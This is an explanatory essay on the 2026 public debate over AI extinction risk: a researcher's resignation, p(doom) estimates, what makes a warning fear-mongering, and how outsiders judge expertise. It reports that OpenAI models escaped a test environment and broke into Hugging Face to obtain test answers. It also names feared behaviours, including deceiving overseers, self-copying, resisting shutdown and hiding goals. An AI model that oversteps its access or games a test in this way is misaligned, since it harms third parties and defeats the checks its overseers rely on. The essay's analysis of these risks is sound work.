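# Fear-mongering and expert judgement in the public debate about AI risk: how sources are called alarmist or credible

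## What the argument over AI alarm is about

Public debate about the dangers of artificial intelligence (AI) is largely about whom to believe. Some researchers, executives and campaigners warn that AI could do enormous harm and might even kill everyone, a possibility known in the field as extinction risk. Critics accuse them of fear-mongering, and those giving the warnings accuse the critics of being naive or paid by the industry. Few members of the public can check the technical claims themselves, so most have to judge them partly by who makes them. The dispute is more than a decade old and reached its largest audience so far in September 2026, when a researcher resigned from one of the leading AI companies and explained why.

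### The resignation and the replies

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old mathematician, announced on X that he had left Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. He had spent three years on pretraining, the first big stage of building a language model, at OpenAI and then for about four months at Anthropic. He wrote that both companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". Superintelligence is a hypothetical AI far more capable than people at nearly everything, and a self-improving one could design its own successors faster than anyone could supervise. TheWrap's *Ex-Anthropic Employee Warns AI 'Could Kill Us All'* (2026) reproduced the thread, in which he also wrote that the people building AI "earnestly believe that it could kill us all by the ...". He said that many staff at OpenAI had not taken in the stakes, while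 those at Anthropic had but raced anyway because they trusted nobody else to be careful.

Coxon's resignation became a major story because of the response from inside Anthropic. Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's work on alignment, the problem of getting an AI system to pursue what its makers intend, wrote that Coxon was right. He put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade above 10% and said that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning a superintelligence. He also wrote that the risk from present models is low, but this got much less attention. Coxon made the same qualification on CNN, saying "Right now there's no risk of extinction," according to International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits, Warning AI Builders Fear It Could Kill Us*. A third Anthropic researcher, Samuel Marks, said in a personal capacity that "the more senior the employee,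 the more concerned they are". *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* (Nolan, 2026) presented his remark alongside Hubinger's.

The Next Web's *AI researchers back an extinction warning as the Pentagon rejects it* reports widely differing reactions to Coxon's post, which passed 150 million views. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel prize for work on neural networks, told the BBC that a 10% risk of extinction did not seem an unreasonable estimate. Emil Michael, the chief technology officer of the US Defense Department, said it was easy to get caught up in "this sort of doom loop". Gary Marcus, an AI researcher and long-standing critic of the industry, took cyberattacks and disinformation seriously but knew of no realistic way for AI to kill everyone. David Sacks, who chairs the US president's council of science advisers, called for a halt to Anthropic's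 planned stock-market listing until someone had investigated the whistleblower's claims.

Others called the posts marketing. Richard Seymour did so in Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026), while granting that Coxon and Hubinger believe what they say. Reporters at Axios saw the posts as closer to candour that the public was owed. In *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026), they wrote that people inside the companies had sounded "increasingly spooked" in private for months.

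### The Hugging Face break-in

Nearly everyone in the argument cites the same event. On 21 July 2026 OpenAI (2026) disclosed that, during an internal test of hacking ability, several of its models had escaped their closed test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to get the answers to the test. OpenAI called it "an unprecedented cyber incident".

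Coxon described it as a warning shot. Security specialists were more inclined to see a familiar security problem. Hall (2026), in *AI insiders fear extinction. Security experts see a familiar fight*, interviewed Artem Dinaburg of the security firm Trail of Bits, who classed the summer's break-ins as security incidents and thought better security practice was the more achievable place to start. Dinaburg would not predict the future, and admitted that alignment looks much harder than his own work. The computer scientist Cal Newport, in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, limited the danger to agents (programs that act repeatedly on a language model's suggestions) that companies equip with hacking tools, strip of safeguards and leave to run unwatched for days. He proposed that companies stop building such agents.

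The incident is good evidence that AI agents can already do unauthorised damage in pursuit of a narrow goal, at least with some safeguards off, as they were in OpenAI's test. It is much weaker evidence that AI threatens human extinction. That conclusion requires a further argument about how capable the next systems will be and whether anyone will be able to control them, and Coxon and Newport disagree about that argument.

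### Which risk, and who is speaking

People who argue about "AI risk" often mean different things by it. Present harms include disinformation, lost work and the power bills that Americans blame on data centres. Misuse means people doing damage with AI's help, for example by designing a biological weapon. Loss of control means that a system acts against its makers' wishes and they cannot stop it. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* lists deceiving overseers, self-copying and resistance to shutdown among the feared behaviours. Extinction is an outcome that either misuse or loss of control might lead to. "Existential risk" includes extinction but also covers a future in which people survive and never regain control.

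In the September exchange, the people who "backed" Coxon did not all make the same claim. Hubinger spoke of the death of all humans, and Marks of "human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)". Paul Christiano, a well-known alignment researcher, wrote that if developers build superintelligence without more robust alignment, he expects humanity to lose control of it permanently, and that "most people could die". Marcus denied that there is a realistic scenario for killing *everyone*, but Christiano had not quite claimed that there was. Sceptics about extinction can also still worry about AI. Newport doubts that agents built on language models can become superintelligent on their own, but he compares giving them more power to letting horses with Gatling guns loose in Times Square.

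The speakers differ as much as the risks. Company staff such as Hubinger can see models that the public cannot, and they draw a salary from the firm. Executives speak for their companies and disagree with one another. Dario Amodei of Anthropic called in mid-September for the industry to slow down, while Mark Zuckerberg of Meta argued that the companies already have good reasons to move at a safe pace. Academics such as Hinton and Newport have technical training, though not always in the kind of system under discussion. Outside critics such as Seymour write about the industry's money and ideology. Campaigners want a particular policy, often a ban or a pause. Forecasters assign probabilities to events and later check how accurate they were.

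Few people stay in one of these categories. Christiano has led alignment work at OpenAI and headed safety at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and he joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation in the same week as the row. A reader could fairly call him an insider, a regulator or an independent expert, depending on the year.

### How the dispute got here

The best-known case that AI could cause human extinction is in the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Bostrom argued that a system's capability and its goals can vary independently, so a very intelligent machine need not care about people. He also argued that almost any goal gives a system reason to keep itself running, protect that goal from change and gather resources. If training gives a capable enough system a goal that nobody intended, the system would also have reason to hide it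 until hiding was no longer necessary.

Seymour objects that a language model has no more goals than a thermostat. He argues that "goal" is researchers' shorthand for a regularity in the output, and that a shorthand cannot cause anything, let alone generate new goals such as self-preservation. The Hugging Face break-in is a difficulty for this objection, because the models did harm whatever we call the thing that drove them. But they were pursuing the score the test had set them, so the episode does not show a machine developing goals of its own.

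For some years the argument took place mostly among philosophers, the founders of AI companies and people on online forums. According to Seymour, who draws on the journalist Karen Hao's history of OpenAI, fears about AI were part of the justification for founding that company in 2015. The argument spread more widely after OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of 2022. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning nonprofit, published an open letter calling on AI companies to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then the newest model, for at least six months. Hinton left Google that May so he could speak freely. At the end of the month the Center for AI Safety, another nonprofit, issued a one-sentence statement ranking the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war as a global priority. The chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed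 it. Because they were warning about a technology their own companies were building, people have been suspicious of the motives behind such warnings ever since.

In September 2025 Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which argues that a superintelligence built with anything like current methods would kill everyone, whichever company or country built it first. Their organization, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, had worked on the problem since long before ChatGPT.

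The message was familiar by the time Coxon posted. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, counted at least four earlier departures or mass statements since 2023 that made much the same point. Jan Leike's resignation from OpenAI in May 2024, in which he complained that safety had lost out to "shiny products", drew 6.1 million views. Mrinank Sharma's resignation from Anthropic in February 2026 drew about one million. In July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of the leading companies (as many as 1,400 in later reports) asked the US government to support tools for deliberately pacing AI development.

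Lichtenberg offers two explanations for why the fifth warning spread so much further. The first is that Americans had turned against data centres in the meantime and were more willing to hear criticism of the industry. The second is what the economist Timur Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein call an availability cascade, in which a claim comes to seem plausible because people keep hearing it. Since a cascade can spread a true claim as easily as a false one, the size of Coxon's audience is not evidence that he is right or wrong.

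Heads of government then joined the argument. Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026), a law firm summary, reports that the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind endorsed Amodei's call to slow down, while Jensen Huang, then chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, dismissed warnings of existential risk as unscientific. It also reports that President Trump told the UN General Assembly that the safety warnings were a "hoax". On 30 November the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, told a parliamentary committee that AI might soon be able to improve itself without human direction. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* set out his plan to seek an international agreement on keeping humans in control.

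### p(doom), doomers and boosters

Hubinger's "above 10%" is an example of what people in the field call p(doom): a speaker's personal probability that AI ends in catastrophe. The notation is borrowed from probability theory, where P(A) stands for the probability of an event A. It began as half-joking shorthand on online forums around 2009 and spread to newspapers in 2023. It has an obvious weakness, which is that "doom" has no agreed definition. Some well-known figures, with the event that each speaker had in mind, look like this:

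| Speaker | Figure | Probability of what |
|---|---|---|
| Evan Hubinger (2026) | above 10% | AI kills all humans within the next decade |
| Geoffrey Hinton (2024) | 10–20% | AI causes human extinction |
| Dario Amodei (2025) | 25% | things go "really, really badly" |
| Paul Christiano (2023) | about 50% | humanity irreversibly messes up its future within ten years of building powerful AI |
| Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta (2024) | below 0.01% | AI wipes out humanity |

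Much of the gap between Christiano's far gloomier estimate here and Hubinger's may come from the wording, since Christiano put the chance of an AI takeover alone at about 20%. Hinton's own judgement puts the risk above 50%, but he lowers it to 10–20% because other informed people disagree with him. A newspaper that prints one number per person has usually chosen for the reader which question and which kind of estimate to report.

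People also dispute whether the numbers mean anything. The newsletter Big Technology calls the risk "completely unquantifiable" and the percentages guesswork that only looks mathematical. Axios reports that people inside an AI laboratory may say 10% to express great uncertainty, whereas people outside hear it as they would hear an airline's safety chief announce a one-in-ten chance of a crash. Both descriptions can be right. An insurer can calculate probabilities from past cases, but there are none here, so these estimates summarise somebody's judgement and are as good as that judgement.

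People who put a high probability on disaster are called "doomers", a label that is often hostile, though some use it cheerfully for themselves. "Booster" is the rough opposite, a person who talks up AI's benefits and dismisses its dangers. The two labels are less useful than they look, partly because the views overlap. Coxon predicts systems that will "revolutionize any field overnight", which a booster could have written, and Amodei expects immense benefits alongside a one-in-four chance of something terrible. Both labels also concern whether powerful AI will turn out well, while much of the real disagreement is over whether AI will become that powerful at all. On that question, doomers and boosters tend to agree with each other and disagree with Newport and LeCun.

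### Three questions in one

Arguments about people like Hubinger usually mix up three questions: whether a claim is true, whether the speaker has grounds for it, and whether a listener should believe it on the speaker's word.

Nobody can tell now whether Hubinger's estimate is right, and even humanity's survival over the decade would be only weak evidence against it. Someone in 2026 might think it equally likely that the risk over the decade is 10% and that it is zero. If humanity is still here in 2036, that person should lower the probability of the 10% risk only from 50% to about 47%, because people would survive such a risk nine times out of ten. Survival would be strong evidence against a much higher forecast, such as near-certain doom.

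The grounds for a claim are easier to examine, and they vary within a single post. Coxon's most quoted sentence is about what his colleagues *believe*. He worked beside them, and Hubinger and Marks publicly confirmed what he said. They are probably as well placed to know as anyone, though none of them polled the staff. The claim that AI *could* in fact kill everyone rests instead on arguments like Bostrom's and on a reading of where the technology is heading. Coxon's charge that neither company acts responsibly has different grounds again. According to Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'*, he told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat its competitors, but he worried about what the pressure of the race would lead to.

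A listener who cannot check the grounds for a warning has to judge whether the speaker probably has them and is reporting them honestly. Axios calls the warnings "impossible to validate or appraise", but also says it seems reckless not to take them seriously, because the speakers see models nobody else can. A speaker's sincerity does not show that a warning is well founded. Big Technology accepts that many in Silicon Valley are truly afraid, but tells readers not to mistake their confidence for knowledge.

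Many of the replies to Coxon did not address one another because they answered different questions. Marcus, who knows of no realistic scenario, disputes that the extinction claim is true. Huang's complaint, "unscientific," is about the grounds for the claim. Trump alleges dishonesty with the word "hoax," but the danger could be real even if he were right about that.

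## What makes a warning fear-mongering

An accusation of fear-mongering combines two complaints that Huang and Trump made separately: that a warning lacks grounds, and that the person giving it is dishonest. It is also a complaint about how that person persuades. A warning is fear-mongering only when the claim goes beyond the speaker's evidence, the speaker uses fear to persuade, and the speaker either knows that the claim goes too far or does not care. If any of these conditions is missing, the speaker is often much less blameworthy.

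### Warnings that fall short of the definition

Some frightening warnings are correct. The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* covers the first reports of radiation injuries in 1896, a credible warning about asbestos in 1898, and a 1974 warning about CFCs, the gases that damage the ozone layer. All of these warnings were based on evidence, and people had good reason to be afraid.

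A claim can also be false without being frightening. In 1995 Martin Rimm, a researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, reported in a law journal that 83.5% of online images were pornographic. *Technopanics, Threat Inflation, and the Danger of an Information Technology Precautionary Principle* (Thierer, 2013) recounts that other researchers discredited the study within weeks and judged it largely a publicity stunt. A percentage in a law journal frightens few people, but *Time* magazine made it frightening with a cover showing a horrified child at a computer screen, and members of Congress quoted Rimm's figures while debating a law against indecent material online. If Rimm was counting on that reaction, he meets all three conditions. If not, he did bad research that other people made frightening.

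People can exaggerate in good faith too. In November 2011 a security blogger reported that Russian hackers had broken a water pump in Springfield, Illinois. A state intelligence centre issued a report on the intrusion, the *Washington Post* ran the story, and Jim Langevin, a congressman who was sponsoring a bill to regulate utilities, said that the "potential attack" should be a wake-up call. Federal investigators then found that a contractor had logged in from a trip to Russia to check the system, and that the pump had failed for an unrelated mechanical reason. Nothing in Thierer's account suggests that anyone made the attack up. They were careless, though, and carelessness can turn into not caring whether a claim is true. Someone who repeats a rumour because it helps a bill pass is closer to fear-mongering than someone who repeats it before the facts are known.

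A careful warning may also fail to come true. In January 2017 police on the Essex coast in England knocked on 2,000 doors ahead of a storm and urged people to leave. Only 140 people registered at an evacuation centre, and press reports suggested that many residents expected another false alarm. RMS (2017), a firm that models catastrophe risks, used the episode to argue that false alarms teach people to ignore later warnings. That harm is real, but it does not make the forecasters fear-mongers, because a forecaster who correctly gives floods a 30% chance will see no flood about seven times out of ten.

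The condition about the speaker's state of mind is the hardest to establish from outside. Proving it requires evidence such as a leaked memo, or the speaker repeating a claim after seeing it refuted. Even Seymour, a critic, accepts that Coxon and Hubinger are sincere, so by Seymour's account they at worst exaggerated, unless they were careless about the grounds for their claims.

### The ransomware paper

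In April 2025, Siegel, Zeijlemaker and colleagues claimed in *Rethinking the Cybersecurity Arms Race* that AI drove 80% of ransomware attacks in 2023 and 2024. Ransomware is malicious software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays. Two of the four authors worked at the MIT Sloan School of Management and two at Safe Security, a cybersecurity company.

The MIT-linked paper on AI and ransomware counted 2,811 attacks and linked 2,272 of them, or 80.83%, to groups it classed as users of AI. It lists eight such groups, and their attacks add up to exactly 2,272, so every attack by a listed group counted as AI-driven, whether or not AI had played any part in it. The evidence that the groups used AI was also thin. For four of the eight, which account for 1,707 of the attacks, the list cites advisories from the US government's cybersecurity agency. Gooding (2025), in *Security Community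 Slams MIT-Linked Report Claiming AI Powers 80% of Ransomware*, pointed out that none of the agency's advisories cited in the paper mention AI.

The security researcher Kevin Beaumont dismissed the findings of an MIT paper on AI-driven ransomware as almost complete nonsense, according to TechRadar's *Well, that is awkward*. Techzine's *Report on AI-driven ransomware gave misleading picture* reports that MIT took the paper down and said a revised version was coming.

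The claim clearly went beyond the evidence. The paper also used fear to persuade, calling the figures "staggering" and telling executives to "act now". It is less clear whether its authors knew the claim was unsupported. They published their method for anyone to check, which suggests they weren't trying to deceive people, but a look at their own sources would have shown them the problem. The paper was alarmist, but calling it fear-mongering requires a guess about what its authors knew. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face a year later, but that does not support a claim about who carried out ransomware attacks in 2023 and 2024.

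### Alarmism, hype, fear appeals and panics

Alarmism is overstating a danger, whatever the speaker's motive, so it includes honest mistakes like the one in Springfield. Hype is overstating what a technology can do. It is often cheerful, as when a salesperson promises that a chatbot will cure cancer next year.

Psychologists use "fear appeal" for any message that tries to change behaviour by describing a harm, whether or not the message is honest. For example, an accurate photograph of a diseased lung on a cigarette packet is a fear appeal.

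"Moral panic" describes what happens in a society, so the term can apply even when everyone involved is sincere. The sociologist Stanley Cohen introduced it in 1972 for episodes in which people come to see a condition, a person or a group as a threat to a society's values. The mass media stereotype the threat, while editors, bishops and politicians condemn it and recognised experts offer diagnoses. Some panics fade, and others lead to new laws.

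Thierer, then a researcher at the Mercatus Center at George Mason University, uses "technopanic" to mean a moral panic about a technology. He defines it as an "intense public, political, and academic response" to new media or technologies, especially when young people use them. This definition would include an intense response to a truly dangerous technology, even though the word "panic" implies that the fear is exaggerated.

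"Threat inflation", a term from foreign-policy studies, is the closest to fear-mongering of the terms that Thierer discusses. The political scientists Jane Cramer and Trevor Thrall define it as an attempt by elites to create concern beyond what "a disinterested analysis would justify". Under this definition, the concern must be excessive and the elites must intend to create it, but they may or may not believe their own claims.

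### Thierer's argument against technopanics

Thierer analyses alarmed arguments using a form he takes from Douglas Walton, who studies argumentation: you fear a situation; if you do A, it will happen to you; so you should not do A. For example, parents fear that violent video games will make their children violent, and conclude that children should not play them. Thierer replies that the evidence for the link is disputed, that upbringing or mental state may explain a child's violence, that children react differently to the same game, and that parents have options other than a ban. He classes such arguments as fallacies or as resting on myths, but the form itself is harmless. "The ice is thin, and if you walk on it you will fall in, so don't" is good advice when the ice is thin. Thierer's objections are to the truth of the premises, which someone has to check case by case.

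Thierer's next premise is that past fears about information technology have mostly turned out to be inflated. Besides Rimm's study and the water pump, he cites the scare over MySpace. In 2006 the US House of Representatives passed a bill, with 410 votes, that would have barred social networks from schools and libraries to protect children from predators, but it died in the Senate. Against this fear, he points to a 2002 study for the Justice Department, which found that only 115 of an estimated 150,200 child abductions were the kind parents dread, in which a stranger takes the child far away. The study is weaker evidence than it looks, because it predates MySpace and because people also feared that adults would use the site to groom children for abuse. He has stronger evidence from the researcher danah boyd, who studied teenagers on these sites and found the perceived dangers completely disconnected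 from the real ones.

He also recalls that privacy advocates in 2004 wanted to stop Gmail from matching advertisements to the contents of emails, and that about 425 million people were using the service by 2012. That shows people accepted the bargain, but not whether they were right to.

Thierer draws on the psychologist Christopher Ferguson to explain how such fears spread. Researchers stake their reputations on a danger, and funders pay to study it. Journalists report the most worrying results, and politicians want to be seen doing something, which gives journalists more to report. No one needs to coordinate the cycle. It could spread a true warning just as well as a false one, so its presence is little evidence of whether the danger is real.

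Finally, Thierer argues that panics erode public trust, distract people from serious risks and lead to controls on information. He traces these controls to the precautionary principle, which he describes as a rule that keeps new technology off the market until its developers prove it harmless. He argues that nobody can prove the absence of all harm, so the rule would in effect forbid everything, including inventions that would have made people safer. He prefers education, better tools for users and learning from mistakes.

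Thierer's argument against precaution, that people learn from their mistakes, works well for webmail but poorly for extinction, because someone has to survive a mistake to learn from it. Thierer himself accepts that governments should keep private citizens from owning uranium because the possible destruction is too great. His argument therefore applies to AI only if AI is more like Gmail than like uranium, which Hubinger and Marcus disagree about.

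He later applied the idea to AI with two co-authors. In *The AI Technopanic and Its Effects*, Weiss-Blatt, Thierer and Barkley (2024) concede that algorithmic systems can pose real threats and that many critics of AI argue soberly. They then list signs of panic in a piece of writing, such as talk of godlike powers and end times, allusions to *The Terminator*, calls for sweeping regulation and failure to mention the drawbacks of the proposed remedy. Their examples include Yudkowsky's 2023 essay in *Time*, in which he urged governments to be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike. Ignoring a remedy's drawbacks weakens an argument. The other signs concern tone and remedy, and a person with excellent evidence of a coming catastrophe would probably call for sweeping regulation too.

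### Alarms that were right

The usual reply to Thierer is that he selected only alarms that came to nothing, which makes alarms in general look unfounded. In *The precautionary principle and false alarms* (2013), Hansen and Tickner tested a list of that kind, gathering 88 health and environmental cases that earlier writers had presented as needless regulation. They counted a case as a false alarm only if regulators had acted on the suspected risk and later science gave at least "high confidence" (67% or more) that the risk did not exist.

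Four of the 88 cases passed the test: the US swine flu scare of 1976, saccharin, food irradiation and a maize blight. In about a third of the cases, the risk was real. For example, critics had dismissed acid rain as little or no threat to American forests, but a US government programme reported in 1996 that it had damaged spruce and fir forests at high altitude, though most forests were not known to be damaged. In another third, the science was still unsettled. Most of the remaining cases were alarms that regulators had never acted on, or decisions that had traded one risk for another.

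The figure of 4 in 88 mainly measures how reliable the critics were, not how often alarms are false, because the list contains alarms that somebody had already called false. The definition of a false alarm is also strict. It excludes the claim that the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine causes autism, which caused great public concern, because no regulator acted on it. Some errors of caution never come to light, such as when a company drops a safe drug after a worrying laboratory test and nobody finds out that it was safe.

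A warning can look exaggerated because people heeded it. After scientists warned in 1974 that CFCs could damage the ozone layer, governments agreed in 1987 to phase the gases out, and the worst predicted ozone loss did not happen. Someone who looked only at the outcome might conclude that the scientists had exaggerated. A fair judgement of a warning has to consider what would have happened without the response, and the record of disasters alone is not enough to establish that.

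### Critics who repeat the sales pitch

Lee Vinsel, a professor of science, technology and society at Virginia Tech, coined the term "criti-hype" for criticism that hypes technology as its sellers do. The critic accepts a company's claim that its product has enormous power without checking it, and adds only that the power is dreadful. Vice's *Big Tech Wants You to Think AI Will Kill Us All* introduced the idea to its readers as a kind of techno-doomerism.

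Vinsel's example is Tristan Harris, a campaigner against the harms of social media. In the film *The Social Dilemma*, Harris said that designers' decisions would cause two billion people to have thoughts they had not intended to have. Vinsel objected that Harris gave no evidence that designers can do this. In Techdirt's *The AI Doomers’ Playbook*, Weiss-Blatt reported the objection and extended it to AI, including the warnings of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. A machine that can persuade anyone of anything would appeal to advertisers, and one that could become superintelligent might appeal to investors. Whether AI companies issue warnings to attract investors is a question about their motives, but Vinsel's objection applies even to critics who have nothing to sell.

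According to the National Education Policy Center's *Start Where the Pain Is*, Vinsel has also complained that academics who deplore the harms of technology tend to study the newest inventions, before they are widely used, and neglect the ones hurting people now. These academics may be drawn to new inventions partly for the status. *Technological Hype and AI in Journalism* (2025) describes how news organisations can benefit from resisting hype as well as from adopting it.

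A critic who agrees with a company about what its product can do may still be right. Vinsel objects to claims that neither of them has tested, and asking the critic for the same evidence one would ask of the company addresses that objection.

### When a false alarm is worth heeding

Acting on a warning can make sense even when the warning is probably wrong. If a precaution costs $1 and prevents $50 of damage when the danger is real, it is worth taking whenever the probability of danger is above 2%, because 2% of $50 is $1. If 19 in 20 such warnings are wrong, someone who acts on twenty of them spends $20 and on average avoids one $50 loss, for a net gain of $30.

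The calculation assumes that the precaution prevents all of the harm. If it prevents only half, the threshold doubles to 4%. The calculation also leaves out RMS's worry that each false alarm makes people less ready to act on the next warning. The surplus of 30 units still outweighs that effect if each of the 19 false alarms does less than about 1.6 units of damage by making people less likely to believe later warnings.

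Wanting people to act on a risk doesn't excuse exaggerating it. If the evidence supports a 5% chance of harm, a speaker can say so, and that gives listeners enough reason to act. A speaker who calls the harm certain deprives them of the probability they need to weigh the risk.

If a precaution sacrifices one unit of value to prevent a loss of 50 million, weighing the loss by its probability justifies the precaution at odds of one in 50 million, which is far lower than anyone can estimate for an event without precedent. Some philosophers make the loss larger still by counting the value of every future generation that extinction would prevent. On that reasoning, anyone who can imagine a bad enough outcome can demand any precaution. Someone else can then imagine an equally large loss caused by the precaution, such as a cure that arrives too late to stop a plague, and the same calculation will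 recommend the opposite. The probability therefore needs its own support, however large the loss.

Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) make a version of this objection after reviewing 81 peer-reviewed papers on AI and existential risk. Risk is normally calculated as the amount of loss times its probability, and they argue that existential risks are especially hard to assess this way because they are speculative. Many of the papers gave numbers anyway. One put the chance of artificial general intelligence, roughly AI as capable as a person at most things, at 5% within a few years. Another estimated that building AI around language models could reduce the risk of catastrophe to about 0.05%. Bareis and colleagues think such figures look more objective than they are, turn authors into "experts" and imply that somebody must act. They also found that hardly any of the papers discussed the chips, money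 and politics that AI development depends on. They would rather researchers examined those conditions than the worst possible outcome.

They are right to ask what supports the figures, but weak support for a 5% estimate does not show that the probability is zero, and they offer no estimate of their own. They write that these futures can be neither proved nor disproved, yet conclude that they are better described as "wishful worries", problems it would be nice to have, than as plausible developments that policymakers should prioritise. The review does not establish that conclusion. Their search also ended in September 2024, so it could not include anything written about the Hugging Face break-in.

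The objection is strongest against arguments that rely entirely on the size of the possible loss. Hubinger's argument also relies on a high probability. If the chance of everyone dying within a decade is above 10%, the danger to people now alive justifies very expensive precautions, even without counting future generations. Hubinger's critics therefore have to dispute the 10% estimate.

### Unfounded reassurance

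The opposite fault is telling people they are safe without enough evidence. The same three conditions apply: the claim of safety goes beyond the evidence, the speaker persuades by soothing people or making worry look foolish, and the speaker knows this or does not care.

The same exceptions apply to reassurances. Federal investigators were correct when they announced that no hacker had broken the pump in Illinois. The writers who played down acid rain may have been sincerely mistaken. A scientist who reports that mobile phones show no sign of harm within ten years of use is not being careless, even if harm appears after twenty. The exceptions do not cover companies that knowingly manufacture doubt. Hansen and Tickner cite leaked documents showing that some regulated businesses recruited reputable scientists, media experts and politicians to call on if their products were linked to a hazard.

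Unfounded reassurance often comes from treating a lack of evidence of harm as evidence of safety. Safety is hard to establish. When Hansen and Tickner wrote, the International Agency for Research on Cancer had classed only one substance as probably not carcinogenic to humans. The European Environment Agency's *More or less precaution?* attributes resistance to precaution partly to vested interests and partly to scientists who wait for very strong evidence before accepting that something does harm. Precaution is also easier to attack than inaction, because its costs are immediate and fall on identifiable people, while the harm from inaction usually comes later and is harder to trace.

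Weiss-Blatt's 2023 article contains two reassurances about AI. Spencer Ante of Meta said that leading providers were taking safety "very seriously" and pointed to their monitoring and their tools for reducing risk. This is evidence of effort, but it does not show whether the effort is enough. LeCun compared "AI doomism" to an apocalyptic religion whose all-powerful being "doesn't actually exist". No such being existed, but the warnings were about systems that companies might build later.

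A person who says that no precaution is needed also has a threshold to meet. In the example with a cost of 1 and a harm of 50, they have to show that the probability of harm is below 2%. Pointing out that nobody has proved the danger is not enough, because an unproved danger can easily have a probability of 5%. Thierer is right that nobody can prove a technology harmless, and a demand for such proof would block everything. But the calculation only requires the people who warn and the people who reassure to estimate the same probability and give their reasons.

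## Who counts as an expert on AI risk, and how an outsider can tell

Few people can estimate the probability of an AI catastrophe themselves. Most rely on the estimate of someone a newspaper or broadcaster has introduced as an expert, so it matters what makes a person an expert. Many later philosophers start from the definition Alvin Goldman gave in *Experts* (2001). An expert in a subject has more true beliefs about it, or fewer false ones, than the great majority of people, and can work out true answers to new questions about it. An expert must also know a substantial amount, not just slightly more than a badly misinformed public.

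Goldman distinguishes expertise from a reputation for it, which a convincing quack can have. But Alberto Giubilini, Rachel Gur-Arie and Euzebiusz Jamrozik argue that on matters affecting the public, nobody has expert authority unless the public regards them as an expert. Watson (2025), in *Expert Authority and Objectivity*, replies that Cassandra, the prophet of Greek myth, was correct even though nobody believed her. Watson's argument is stronger. If authority depended on public recognition, a researcher whom the public had ignored could gain it just because a post went viral, without learning anything.

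### Why AI risk strains the definition

Goldman distinguishes the main questions of a field from questions about the evidence and how prominent researchers assess it. An expert in the strong sense knows a great deal about both kinds of question. Someone who knows only the evidence and those researchers' views is an expert in a weaker sense, even if their own conclusions are mostly wrong.

Hinton's estimate of the risk of human extinction from AI is at least 1,000 times LeCun's. The two shared the 2018 Turing Award, the top prize in computer science, for their work on neural networks, and both know the arguments. At least one of them is badly wrong about extinction, and nobody can yet show which, so an outsider can safely call them experts on it only in the sense that they know the arguments.

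In the handbook chapter *Experts*, Grundmann argues that defining experts by their true beliefs lets in the wrong people. He imagines Max, who cannot do advanced mathematics but has a world-famous mathematician friend who instantly answers anything he asks. Max has far more true mathematical beliefs than most people, but he is still not a mathematician. Grundmann prefers to define an expert as someone who has more evidence than most people, reasons better from it, and is competent enough as a result. This definition suits AI better. Company researchers do have evidence that others lack, but an employee who has merely picked up the opinions of brilliant colleagues is no more an expert than Max is.

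The words "competent enough" matter too. Grundmann counts the ancient astronomer Ptolemy as an expert for his time, although Ptolemy thought that the sun went round the earth. He does not count Franz Gall, the phrenologist, because nobody can competently read character from the shape of a skull. When Big Technology calls the risk of extinction "completely unquantifiable", it puts the people who offer percentages in Gall's company. Their best defence is that the risk depends on smaller questions, some of which people can study:

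| Question | Who studies it |
|---|---|
| How capable will AI systems become, and how soon? | machine-learning researchers, forecasters |
| Will developers be able to control what the systems pursue? | alignment researchers |
| Could a hostile system get the means to kill everyone? | security specialists, biologists |
| Would companies and governments fail to stop it? | economists, political scientists |

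Suppose, for simplicity, that extinction requires a bad answer to all four questions, and that a researcher gives each bad answer a 60% chance once the earlier ones have happened. Multiplying the four chances gives about 13%. A colleague who agrees about capability but gives each of the other three bad answers a 30% chance arrives at about 1.6%. The first estimate is eight times the second, even though the two researchers agree about the part that machine learning covers. Skill at building models helps in judging capability and, to some extent, control, but much less in judging viruses or the behaviour of governments.

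### Epistemic trespassing

Philosophers call it "epistemic trespassing" when an expert passes judgement outside their own field. Nathan Ballantyne's work shaped the discussion of this problem. Levy (2024), in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, uses the term narrowly, for an expert in one field who settles a question in another by assessing the evidence personally instead of relying on that field's experts. Working with experts in another field, or asking them awkward questions, does not count. Levy regards trespassers as unreliable, partly because they may not know enough about the new field to tell whether they are doing well in it. Ballantyne allows that skills sometimes transfer, and Levy accepts that outsiders can do better than insiders if a field is corrupt.

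It can be hard to tell where a field ends. William Happer, a physicist, denies that people are causing climate change, and the philosopher Johnny Brennan treats him as trespassing on a field outside his expertise. Levy points out that climate science relies on physicists, so Happer's profession alone does not show that he is trespassing. The boundary is even harder to draw for AI risk, which has no settled field of its own. Nearly everyone who estimates the probability of extinction is trespassing on at least one of the four questions, so it is more useful to ask which questions fall outside a person's expertise than whether any do.

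Hinton is an expert on how well neural networks learn. He is an amateur on how governments would respond to a dangerous one, and probably on consciousness too. According to the British magazine Prospect, very few cognitive scientists share his suspicion that today's AI is conscious. But he acknowledges the limits of his own judgement when he lowers his estimate of extinction risk out of deference to others.

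Huang trained as an electrical engineer and ran the leading maker of AI chips, so he knows a great deal about how fast computing power is growing. That knowledge is little help in judging the evidence on control and catastrophe, which he dismisses as unscientific. He also had a financial interest in AI, because his company sold the chips.

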